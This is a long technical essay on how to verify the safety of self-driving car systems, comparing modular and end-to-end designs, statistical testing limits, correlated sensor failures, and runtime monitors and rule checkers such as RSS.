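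There is little direct evidence that the formula works for end-to-end policies, and its assumption that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss may not hold for them. A policy that detects stopped cars but brakes late will produce many near misses before it crashes, but one that fails to detect a black car at dusk may hit the first one it encounters, with no near misses beforehand. Time to collision also misses the policies in Gao and colleagues' tests that left the road without coming near another vehicle. A developer could check the method on minor collisions, which are common enough to count, by using near misses in one half of the fleet's data to predict how many occur in the other half.

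### Takeovers hide the outcome

When a safety driver takes over, nobody finds out what the policy would have done next, a problem statisticians call censoring. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse the incident afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed.

Suppose a test covers a million kilometres with 40 takeovers and no crashes. The zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of three crashes per million kilometres, but that limit applies to the policy with a driver ready to take over. If one takeover in ten prevented a crash, the policy alone would have had four crashes, and if half of them did, it would have had 20. Leaving the takeovers out makes the estimate worse, because drivers intervene when a crash looks likely. They also tend to drive the rest of the difficult stretch themselves, so the policy covers less distance where it is weakest.

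The tester should therefore report a range, from counting no takeovers as crashes to counting all of them. Simulating what the policy would have done without the takeover can narrow this range, to the extent that the simulator is realistic. The number of takeovers alone is a poor measure of safety, since a nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one.

### Keeping test cases out of training

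Takeovers are also valuable training data. Yang and colleagues' TakeAD method uses them to build pairs of better and worse behaviour and trains the policy to prefer the better one. Once a developer has done this with the 40 takeovers, retesting the policy on them can show only whether the repair worked on those cases. Koopman's second car would pass a retest on every surprise its developers had fixed, but would still meet about 990 new ones in the next billion miles.

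Scoring rules can also leak into training. Yang and colleagues report that some developers use NAVSIM's score directly as a training reward. On Waymo's dataset, Poutine was trained on the rater-based score and scored 7.986, the highest of the methods Xu and colleagues compare. It may well drive better, but part of its lead could come from learning what the formula rewards. Xu and colleagues guard against simpler leaks by withholding the test labels and including cities that appear only in the test set.

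Even choosing between versions on a test set tends to make the chosen version's failure rate look too low. If 20 versions all fail in 5% of situations and a developer tries each on the same 1,000 recordings, the best-scoring one will appear to fail in about 3.7%. The developer then needs new recordings to measure the chosen version.

Old failures are still useful for checking that a fault hasn't returned. To measure how well a repair works, the tester needs cases from other drives, and preferably other places, because two clips from one drive can be nearly identical. The tester would need about 3,000 encounters with a stopped car at dusk, all without a failure and none used in the repair, to show that a retrained policy now fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such encounters.

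## Is a modular system easier to verify?

By the same rule, if the tester can only watch the whole car, showing that a policy fails in fewer than one in a billion encounters takes about three billion encounters without a failure. In a modular system, the tester can also measure each part, which makes faults easier to locate. Some engineers argue that combining these measurements also makes it practical to demonstrate very low failure rates, but this depends on assumptions that can be as hard to check as the failure rate itself.

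### Multiplying small failure rates

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stated the argument mathematically in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). Both worked at Mobileye, which sells driving systems built from separate modules, so they had a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can check the mathematics.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system, tested as a whole, fails at a rate of at most ε or at least 2ε. At a rate of 2ε, the first failure takes 1/(2ε) examples on average, so a tester with far fewer examples will probably see no failures either way. Validation therefore needs on the order of 1/ε examples, as the zero-failure rule also implies.

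Now take a modular car that detects every vehicle in the image and then reacts to those in a dangerous position. Let *z*₁ mean that the car misses a vehicle, and *z*₂ that the vehicle is in a dangerous position. The chance of both is

P[*z*₁ and *z*₂] = P[*z*₂] · P[*z*₁ | *z*₂],

where the last term is the chance of a miss given that the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this is no higher than the chance of missing a vehicle in general, because dangerous vehicles are close and therefore easier to detect. They also expect unusual vehicles to appear at the roadside more often than directly ahead. If so, the tester can use every vehicle in the recordings. A tractor on the verge provides evidence about detecting tractors even if the car never had to brake for one.

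Adding a radar detector beside the camera detector should reduce the risk further, if the two rarely miss the same vehicle. To express this, they call *z*₁ *c*-approximately independent of *z*₂ if

P[*z*₁ | *z*₂] ≤ *c* · P[*z*₁].

If *c* is 1, a miss by one detector doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. If a failure requires *T* such events at once, its probability is at most *c*ᵀ times the product of their separate probabilities.

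In their example, three events each have a probability of one in a million and *c* is 1.1. The bound is 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁸ (the paper prints 1.34). If each example were a second of driving, that would be one failure in 24 billion years. By their formula, about 16 million examples without any of the three events would establish the three separate rates with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system directly would take more than 2 × 10¹⁸ examples.

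Any design allows part of this saving. A tester of a monolithic policy can also measure how often vehicles are in dangerous positions, test the policy only in those situations, and multiply that frequency by the failure rate. But the tester can't use the tractor on the verge to test detection, because the policy's path doesn't show whether it detected the tractor.

### Two detectors in low sun

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume approximate independence and do not test it. If failures are correlated, multiplying their rates can badly underestimate how often they happen together. Suppose low sun makes up 1% of driving, vehicles are equally common in all light, and two camera detectors miss vehicles only in low sun. Each misses 1% of the vehicles it encounters in low sun, independently of the other. Each detector's overall miss rate is therefore 1 in 10,000, and multiplying the two rates predicts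 that both will miss the same vehicle 1 time in 100 million. The correct rate is 1 in 1 million, which is 100 times higher.

| | Low sun (1%) | Other driving (99%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A misses | 1% | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Detector B misses | 1% | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Both miss, by multiplying the overall rates | | | 0.00000001 |
| Both miss, in fact | 0.01% | 0 | 0.000001 |

Multiplying the overall rates gives a predicted shared miss rate of one in 100 million vehicles, but the true rate is one in a million. Detector B misses vehicles only when the sun is low, and low sun raises detector A's chance of a miss from 0.0001 to 0.01, so *c* is 100. With a third detector of the same kind, the prediction would be wrong by a factor of 10,000. If the two detectors learned from the same faulty labels and always missed the same vehicles, the joint rate would be 0.0001, and adding the second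 detector would not reduce misses.

A different type of sensor can help a lot. Suppose a radar replaces detector B and misses one vehicle in 10,000 whatever the light. The joint rate is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million, as the multiplication predicts. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a similar design, with cameras, radar and lidar as independent paths. However, unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely if any one of three sensors can trigger the brakes, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*.

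The assumption about dangerous vehicles can fail too. A car that emerges from behind a lorry is dangerous partly because the lorry hid it. An overturned lorry may lie across the lane, and its unusual appearance can make it harder to detect. Similarly, a detector may miss a car in only one frame out of 10,000 on average, but after one miss it is far more likely to miss the car in the next frame, because whatever hid the car is usually still there.

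### The cost of checking independence

A tester could try to measure *c* by collecting the vehicles that detector B missed and counting how many detector A missed as well. To show with 95% confidence that *c* is at most 1.1, the tester would need about 27,000 vehicles that detector B missed, all of them detected by detector A. Since detector B misses one vehicle in 10,000, this takes about 272 million vehicles. Directly showing that the joint rate is at most 1.1 in 100 million takes the same number, so confirming independence with data from ordinary driving does not reduce the testing needed.

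Finding a dependence takes less data. If *c* is 100, either three million ordinary vehicles or 30,000 vehicles in low sun would give a 95% chance of at least one shared miss. One shared miss in three million ordinary vehicles would be strong evidence against a predicted rate of one in 100 million.

The tester can get a better estimate by multiplying the miss rates within each slice and then adding the results. In low sun, the two detectors are independent, so the tester can multiply 1% by 1% and then by the 1% of driving that is in low sun. This gives the correct rate of one in a million, and a few thousand vehicles in low sun are enough to estimate the two miss rates. But this method works only if the tester has listed every condition that affects both detectors. If both also miss more vehicles on wet roads at night, they may be dependent within a slice that looked uniform.

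Engineering choices can supply some of the missing evidence. Sensors that work on different physical principles, separate training data and separate teams are all reasons to expect a low *c*. But that expectation is still a judgement, and we would need a lot of confidence in those reasons to support a figure such as 10⁻¹⁸.

### Crashes in which every module worked

Even perfect independence would leave a second gap. For a system with *k* safety functions, such as avoiding vehicles and avoiding pedestrians, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive the bound

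P[system fails] ≤ 2 · (P[*g*₁] + … + P[*gₖ*]) + P[system fails | every function worked],

where *gⱼ* is a failure of function *j*. (The factor of 2 comes from assuming that all the functions work at least half the time.) They regard the last term, the residual, as covering events beyond the developers' control, such as a tyre exploding, and assume that it is close to zero.

The residual can cover much more than tyres. If nobody built a function for avoiding mattresses, hitting a mattress counts in the residual. So does a crash caused by two modules that each pass their own tests but fail when combined. Suppose the perception module passes if it places objects within 50 cm of their true positions, and the planner passes if it leaves 40 cm of clearance when given perfect positions. The planner can then steer the car into an object that the perception module has placed 45 cm too far away.

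Engineers can close that gap by requiring 60 cm of clearance. More generally, they can define "worked" so strictly that a crash is impossible when every module works. The residual then disappears, but the cases it covered now count as module failures and raise the module failure rates. Some of those cases are hard to test in isolation.

The only general way to measure the residual is to test the complete car. After a million trials without a failure, the upper bound on the residual is still about three in a million. The upper bound for the whole system is about the same, even if the module terms add up to only 10⁻¹². A modular system therefore still needs whole-car testing, unless there is some other reason to believe that the residual is tiny.

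### What an object list leaves out

Developers of end-to-end policies consider failures between modules a central weakness of modular systems. Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) set out the position of the British company Wayve in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*. They accept that modern perception works well but object to the hand-designed description of the world that it passes to later modules. A person walking a bicycle, for instance, may fit neither "pedestrian" nor "cyclist". *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) similarly notes that the usual practice of reducing moving objects to three-dimensional boxes removes visual cues that a learned policy could have used.

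Elluswamy (2025), Tesla's head of AI, made the same case in the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. He called the interface between perception and planning ill-defined and said that it can lose critical information, including how uncertain the perception module is. Suppose that module is 60% confident that there is a pedestrian at the kerb. If it lists only objects above 70%, the planner gets no information about the possible pedestrian. Lowering the threshold to 50% would include the detection, but the planner may then treat a shadow as a person.

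In one of Elluswamy's clips, a Tesla waits for chickens to finish crossing, and in another it reverses and drives around geese that are standing still. In a third, a car ahead loses control on a motorway, and the Tesla begins to brake at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car has hit the barrier and bounced back toward the Tesla's lane. Tesla chose the clips, so they show what the policy can do but not how often it does it. A modular system could also handle these cases if its developers had thought to pass information between modules about whether a bird is about to cross or a car is out of control.

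A second objection is that modules can score well in a car that drives badly. Guan and colleagues warn that detection metrics may be only weakly related to planning, and Datagen's *Solving Autonomous Driving at Scale* describes perception metrics as a substitute for the real task. Suppose a test contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are in the car's path. One detector misses 200 vehicles, all parked on the other side of the road. Another misses 50, all in the car's path. The second detector scores higher, 99.5% compared with 98%, but would cause far more crashes.

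Testers of a modular system can respond by scoring perception only on the vehicles that matter, but which vehicles matter depends partly on the planner. A car in the next lane is irrelevant until the planner selects a lane change, so the perception test has to cover everything the planner might do.

Prediction is even harder to test in isolation. As Hawke and colleagues point out, it inherits errors from perception and depends on the plan, because other drivers react to what the car does. When the car joins a motorway from a slip road, another driver may let it in if it signals and speeds up, or carry on if it hesitates. A forecast that ignores the car's plan has to be wrong in one of those cases, even if it matches the recording perfectly.

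These objections mostly support the claim that end-to-end policies can drive better. They are weaker as arguments about verification, where the companies concede much of the difficulty. Elluswamy said that Tesla's earlier modular approach was much easier to debug, and that evaluation was the hardest of the three problems in the talk. Hawke and colleagues listed interpreting failures among the field's unsolved challenges. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argued that nobody can expect to trace an intelligent machine's decision to a single line of code. Kendall also accepted that more data alone won't remove hallucinations and that the design has to support a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

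Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) of Mobileye also make a concession in *Autonomous decisions*. They accept that a readable model of the car's surroundings may be too simple to reflect reality fully, which would limit how well the system can drive. They still maintain that each module needs exponentially less data than a monolithic policy. They suggest that an end-to-end policy can gain some of this advantage by learning to output detected objects through a separate branch, because it can then learn about tractors, for example, from those at the roadside.

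That may well reduce the data needed for training, but it doesn't similarly reduce the data needed for testing unless the planner uses the branch's detections.

### What the mixed designs leave readable

By 2026, several of the largest developers had settled between the two positions. These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can't check most of them:

| Company | Readable while the car drives | Also used for driving, but not readable |
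|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Objects and their attributes, road layout, forecasts, paths | Learned features from both encoders |
| General Motors | Tracked objects, maps, paths | Learned features from a shared encoder |
| Mobileye | Separate outputs from perception and planning | None described |
| NVIDIA | The classical stack's outputs, both proposed paths, the arbiter's choice | The end-to-end policy's internal features |
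| Tesla | Objects, occupancy, traffic lights and explanations, on request | The policy's internal features |

Waymo started with a modular system. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's many early specialised models as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale, but also rejects a single black box. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which one encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that forecasts what other road users will do and plans the path. The parts exchange learned features, and the developers train them together, but the system also outputs explicit objects and road elements.

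Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that if engineers know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the first encoder found them all. If it missed a pedestrian, that is evidence of a perception fault, even if the car stopped. A complete object list is weaker evidence that perception worked, because the decoder, like UniAD's planner, also receives features that people can't read. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also lists rationales and text among the outputs, and testers would have to check whether these affect the path.

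General Motors describes much the same structure as Mobileye and also calls it compound AI. In *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), the path generator receives both the decoded objects and the learned features, and hand-written limits based on physics and drivable space are then applied to its paths. Agarwal claims that this allows component-level testing and makes it clearer which part caused a failure, but gives no measurements. The claim is plausible for perception but less certain for the path generator, because a tester who edits the object list leaves the features unchanged, so the two inputs contradict each other.

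Mobileye's description is the closest to a traditional modular system, since its engineers develop perception, planning and actuation independently, and it best fits the multiplication argument. Waymo and General Motors combine their sensors inside an encoder, so neither description includes separate camera and radar detectors whose miss rates a tester could multiply. Combining sensors early probably improves detection, because weak evidence from two sensors can add up to a confident result, but it also removes the separate detectors that would have let a tester measure each sensor's contribution.

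NVIDIA's mixed design keeps the end-to-end policy and the classical stack separate, with an arbiter between them. A tester can read the classical stack's list of objects, but it shows only what that stack detected, not what the end-to-end policy detected. If the policy's path runs through a stopped car on that list, the tester still doesn't know why. The arbiter may prevent the crash, and so may a separate path-checking layer like Waymo's, but how well such checkers work is a question about runtime monitoring.

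Elluswamy says Tesla's policy can also output objects and explanations when prompted, though he added that only the control actions matter in the end. Tesla may therefore have many of the same readable outputs as Waymo. A tester would need to know whether each system has to compute these outputs to reach a decision, and neither company's descriptions here give enough detail to tell. Understanding AI says both sides are probably exaggerating the contrast, and notes that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

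### Few comparisons on equal data

Both sides say experience supports them. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Waymo gave no figures for this, and Axios pointed out that the standard Waymo wants others to meet favours a company with a long head start. Nebot and Berrio Perez, by contrast, write that by 2024–2025 end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular stacks in performance and passenger comfort. These claims could both be true, because driving without anyone at the wheel requires much lower failure rates than satisfying a driver who supervises the system.

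Comparing products can't isolate the effect of the architecture, because they also differ in sensors, maps, training data and operating areas. A camera-only Tesla and a Waymo with lidar would perform differently in low sun even with the same software architecture.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz made a particularly weak comparison in 2024, setting Tesla's results against Mobileye's target. They cited crowdsourced data suggesting that version 12.3.6 of Tesla's system drove about 300 miles, or roughly ten hours, between critical interventions, and compared this with Mobileye's goal of ten million hours between failures. They also cited Waymo as proof that an engineered system can be good enough for driverless operation. But Waymo now says it trains its model end to end, so advocates of either approach can claim its record as evidence.

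Controlled comparisons of modular and end-to-end designs on equal data appear to be scarce. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, identifies the lack of comprehensive direct comparisons as a research gap and reviews the literature without running driving experiments. Kapse proposes 12 yes-or-no criteria for choosing an architecture and reports that they led to a correct or partly correct recommendation for seven of ten published systems, where "correct" means matching what the developers built. A match doesn't show that the developers chose well, or that their choice made the system easier to verify.

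Look's planner experiment comes closer, because UniAD's learned planner and the hand-written ones shared a perception network. Look traced some of the crashes to the learned planner using the readable outputs, but most remained unexplained. The experiment also gives little evidence of how a policy trained without such outputs would have driven.

A fair test of verifiability would have to measure more than driving scores, since the system that drives best may be the hardest to test. Researchers could train a modular, a mixed and a monolithic system on the same recordings with the same sensors and computing power, then plant known faults, for example by removing all trailers from the training data. Independent teams would test the systems without being told about the faults. The researchers would measure how many test hours each team needed to find a fault, how often it named the right cause,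 and how accurately it estimated the crash rate.

### What remains valid after an update

Another apparent advantage of module tests is that a developer can reuse their results. Suppose a modular system's detector has passed 16 million examples, and the developer then changes only the planner to make braking smoother. The detector has not changed, so its measured miss rate still applies to the same kind of driving.

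Joint training removes this advantage. According to Understanding AI, error signals in Waymo's system flow back from the decoder into both encoders during training. A change intended to make braking smoother can therefore also change how the system detects vehicles. The results from the 16 million examples apply to the previous encoder, so the developer has to test the new one.

A developer who kept the recordings and labels can repeat the test without driving again, by running the new encoder on all the recordings. This is an advantage over a monolithic policy that has no readable detections to compare with the labels. But the recordings become less reliable evidence if developers keep choosing versions that do well on them.

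The repeated tests also have to count vehicles that both camera detectors miss. Suppose that after an update each detector still misses one vehicle in 10,000, but the two now rely on the same learned features. If *c* rises from 1 to 100, the rate of shared misses goes from one in 100 million to one in a million. Testing each detector separately would not show this increase.

A traditional modular system also needs retesting after a change. According to Datagen's account of modular development, changing one part means reworking its interfaces with the others. A new planner may also use information that the old one ignored. For example, if it uses the speeds of cars 150 metres away, an unchanged detector that estimates speed poorly at that distance can now cause bad braking. The detector's old test results are still correct, but they may not cover the estimates the new planner uses.

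Developers can freeze the encoder and retrain only the planner, which preserves more of the old evidence but loses some of the benefits of joint training. They also have to test each version that goes into a car. Waymo, for example, transfers what its large models have learned to smaller ones on board, and General Motors plans to derive a range of products from one system in this way.

Fixing individual failures raises the same difficulty. Mobileye's *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving* says developers must correct any reproducible mistake immediately without making the system worse overall. A modular design may help them find the faulty part, but only tests of the complete car can show that the repair did no harm elsewhere. Elluswamy says Tesla reruns old failures with new networks in a learned simulator. These reruns can't reveal new faults. In 2021, Hawke and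 colleagues described quick revalidation of a learned driver as an open question.

Even if repairs never caused new faults, they could take years. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a million cars that each drive for an hour a day and share 1,000 possible faults, each of which occurs once in a billion hours. The fleet has one failure per day at first, and developers have to fix 900 of the faults to make failures ten times rarer. The expected time is about 2,300 days, or 6.3 years, because discoveries slow down as fewer faults remain. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate about three years because they assume that developers discover a different fault every day.

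They present this as a problem for end-to-end policies, but a modular system with the same 1,000 faults would also need 6.3 years. It would improve faster only if one repair often fixed several faults, or if module tests caught faults before they appeared in the fleet. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that end-to-end systems often improve much more slowly with data than classical theory predicts. Measuring how many faults each repair removes in both kinds of system would test more directly which design improves faster.

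## Can faults be caught while the car is driving?

If rare faults take years to find and fix, customers' cars will drive with some of them in the meantime. A runtime monitor can reduce the harm by checking the system during driving and warning or intervening when the situation looks unsafe. Some monitors use the policy's camera images or internal activity to estimate whether it is about to fail. Others check its proposed path against explicit rules. Both approaches prevent crashes in simulation. But the published failure predictors raise far too many false alarms to control the brakes on public roads, and a rule checker can't prevent a crash with an object that is missing from its own data.

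### Unfamiliar images and disagreeing networks

SelfOracle, an early monitor for driving networks, measures how unusual the camera image is. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reproduce it. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained the autoencoder on images from normal driving, so it reproduces similar images well but makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones, such as heavy rain at night. SelfOracle averages the error over recent frames and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold. To set the threshold, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and chose the level that only 5% or 1% of those errors should exceed.

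They tested three steering networks in a simple simulator, adding darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came more than about four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These are the results for one of the two best autoencoders, with false alarms as a share of three-second windows:

| Threshold | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions | Share of alarms that were real |
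|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but neither threshold produced both figures. At a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, the driver would get about one false alarm a minute in normal conditions. Stocco and Calzana also report warnings up to six seconds before the car failed, but caution that their simulator made the weather worse gradually, so the images were unusual long before then.

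The bigger weakness is that unfamiliar conditions aren't always dangerous, and familiar ones aren't always safe. An empty road in light snow may be no problem, while a policy may drive into a stopped car on a clear day. SelfOracle was also the earlier failure predictor that Naziri and Stocco's forecasts of vehicle movements outperformed in simulation. (Tesla's degradation detection, which is meant to notice when camera images become too poor, also monitors the input.)

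Another possible warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, retrained parts of UniAD and VAD five times each and measured how far apart the five planned endpoints were. They compared plans that came too close to another road user with plans that didn't. The dangerous plan had the more scattered endpoints in only 60% of comparisons for UniAD and 63% for VAD, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks that learn from the same recordings can make the same mistake, and they can also produce different but safe plans, such as passing a parked van or waiting behind it.

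### Learning to predict failures

A newer approach trains the monitor on the policy's own failures. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran three policies on Bench2Drive and recorded their internal features along with every collision, red-light or stop-sign violation and route deviation. They trained linear probes to recognise the two seconds before a failure. The probes score the features for other road users, the car's own motion and the map separately, and the method combines these scores, giving the highest ones the most weight. Calculating the score adds less than 3% to the policy's running time.

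With the threshold set so that no more than 5% of safe frames triggered an alert, the results were:

| Policy | Failures with an alert beforehand | Average warning, counting missed failures as zero | Average warning when there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 0.70 s | about 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 73% | 1.12 s | about 1.6 s |
| VAD | 71% | 1.23 s | about 1.7 s |

Liang and colleagues chose these thresholds using the test routes. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand and tested the monitor on 220 new Bench2Drive routes, it alerted before 69% to 72% of failures and in 2.7% to 6.4% of safe frames. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, it alerted before 50% to 68% of failures.

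The detection rates are less impressive than they look, because a single alert at any point in the last two seconds before a failure counts as a success. One rival monitor ranked DriveTransformer's frames no better than chance but still gave an alert before 32% of the failures, so the 50% detection rate is better compared with 32% than with zero.

The 1.4 seconds could be enough for an automatic brake, but not for a supervising driver. A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about 0.9 seconds at that speed. An automatic brake that responds at once could therefore stop the car before it hit a stationary one, but a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit it before starting to brake.

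Xiong and colleagues did connect their monitor to the brakes. RiskMonitor combines UniAD's internal features with the distances between the planned path and the paths UniAD predicts for other road users. They tested it in NeuroNCAP, which renders near-crash scenarios from real recordings, and compared it with a simple rule that checks only whether the planned and predicted paths come too close. After the first alarm, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there. These are the collision rates:

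| Other road user | UniAD alone | With RiskMonitor | With the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Head-on | 85.2% | 55.6% | 81.6% |

This is a large improvement, but the simple rule achieves most of it except in head-on scenarios, where the other car approaches fast and can hit even a stationary car. Every scenario was dangerous, so the tests didn't penalise braking for no reason. Comparing the results with a blind probe that brakes at the start of every run would show how much of the improvement came from recognising danger, but Xiong and colleagues don't report that comparison.

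### Why nearly every alarm would be false

On ordinary roads, failures are so rare that false alarms dominate. Suppose a policy fails in one of every 100,000 minutes, and its monitor raises an alarm in 1% of the minutes in which nothing is wrong. Even if the monitor catches every failure, 100,000 minutes of driving produce one real alarm and about 1,000 false ones. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

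*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of minutes with a failure, *d* is the share of failures the monitor catches, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. If it catches 70% of failures, the result is:

| False-alarm rate per minute | False alarms in 100,000 minutes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 6.5% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

Current monitors are far from the last row of the table. On real recordings from nuScenes, Xiong and colleagues found that RiskMonitor caught 34% to 54% of dangerous episodes, depending on the policy, when they allowed one false alarm every two minutes. To catch 71% to 84%, they had to allow one every 30 seconds. They note that their 50 minutes of test driving was too short to measure a rate of one false alarm per hour. By the zero-failure rule, showing a rate below one in 100,000 minutes would take about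 5,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can change after the developer sets the threshold. *RESCUE* (2026), which tested monitors on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, reports that one monitor with a target rate of 5% raised false alarms 26.5% of the time in use. If the robot carried on as normal, every monitor tested usually raised the alarm too late for the robot to recover.

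The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. An alarm every two minutes is still useful to a developer choosing which video to save, and one that slightly increases the following distance does little harm. Hard braking on a motorway is much worse, because a driver who is following one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car ahead if it brakes as hard as their own car can. With 1,000 false stops for every 0.7 failures caught, the monitor would do more harm than good if more than about one false stop in 1,400 caused a crash as serious as those failures.

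### Checking the path against a safe distance

A rule checker doesn't need to predict whether the policy will fail. It takes the proposed path and tests whether it breaks a rule, so it also works with a monolithic policy. The best-known rules for this are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye proposed in 2017. Under RSS, a car following another must stay at least this far behind:

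*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*_f² / (2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the car behind and *v*_f that of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car behind accelerates at up to *a* during its response time ρ, then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than *B*.

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped one at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a response time ρ of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration *a* of 2 metres per second squared during that time, and a braking rate *b* of 4 metres per second squared afterwards. The safe distance is then 6.9 + 0.25 + 27.7 = 34.9 metres. If the stopped car is 60 metres ahead, the checker can let the policy continue, but it must intervene if the car gets within 35 metres without braking properly. The guarantee depends on these assumptions. If the road is wet and the car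 can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 44 metres.

A checker that predicts further ahead can intervene earlier, but it may also reject more good plans. In a small experiment, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that predicting only one or two steps ahead gave warnings too late to be useful. False rejections rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight. Each average seems to come from about six runs, so the drop may be noise.

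The formula also needs the position and speed of the stopped car. If the checker gets them from the policy's own detections, any car the policy missed is also missing from the calculation. RiskMonitor has this problem on UniAD, which passes on only the objects it tracks. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 79% of collisions with objects UniAD had detected but only 17.5% of collisions with objects UniAD had missed. On VAD, it caught both kinds at about the same rate, so some planners' internal features evidently contain useful information about objects missing from their detections.

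A checker is more useful if it has information that the policy lacks. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) adds safety penalties to DiffusionDrive's training and checks its plans during driving. The check generates slightly different versions of the preferred path, adds the planner's second and third choices, and picks the safest according to a map and the model's own predictions of other road users. On NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, the number scoring zero fell from 653 to 340. Cases of leaving the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, but the collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3.

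One would expect this if the map supplied new information and the model's own predictions did not. The comparison is imperfect because Sural and Rajkumar changed the training at the same time and don't separate the two effects. NAVSIM also uses the map to decide whether a path leaves the drivable area, so on that measure the checker had the same information used to compute the score.

### A parallel stack in a production car

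Carmakers can give the checker its own perception by running a second driving system alongside the policy. The Mercedes-Benz CLA does this with a design from NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the car, an end-to-end stack does the core driving and a classical stack adds guardrails. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the parallel classical stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

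A product brief from NVIDIA (2025) suggests that the general design uses both approaches to monitoring. Its diagram includes a check for anomalies and uncertainty, safety guardrails, and an output that is either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. The modular stack in the diagram has its own perception, prediction and planning, so it could catch a stopped car that the end-to-end policy missed, provided its perception detects the car.

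A driving model and the software that checks it can fail in the same situations, even if they are separate. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the checks on its Alpamayo model independent, but if the model and the checks use the same cameras, both can miss the same car, like the two detectors in low sun.

None of these documents reports how often the classical stack intervenes. Kani cites the CLA's Euro NCAP award as Best Performer of 2025, but the award covers the whole car, including its crash protection and automatic emergency braking. It doesn't show how well the end-to-end policy drives without the checker, or how many of the policy's bad plans the checker stops.

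The car also needs something safe to do when it detects a failure. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* says that a driver-assistance system should return control to the driver, while a more automated one must keep operating safely until it reaches a minimal-risk condition. Returning control helps little if the warning comes one second before a crash. Stopping doesn't depend on a human reacting, but a car that stops in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. One cause can also stop many cars at once, as when the San Francisco power outage stalled hundreds of Waymo robotaxis. A parallel stack that can drive to the roadside is safer than one that can only brake, though developers have to test that manoeuvre too.

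### Counting the interventions

A good checker can make a worsening policy look stable. In this invented example, an update makes the policy propose ten times as many dangerous paths, but most of the new ones are easy to catch:

| Per million km | Dangerous paths proposed | Stopped by the checker | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| After the update | 100 | 99 | 1 |

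The car now depends much more heavily on the checker, but a developer who counts only crashes would see no change. If the checker caught only half of these paths, for example because of a dirty sensor, the old version would crash five times per million kilometres and the new one 50 times.

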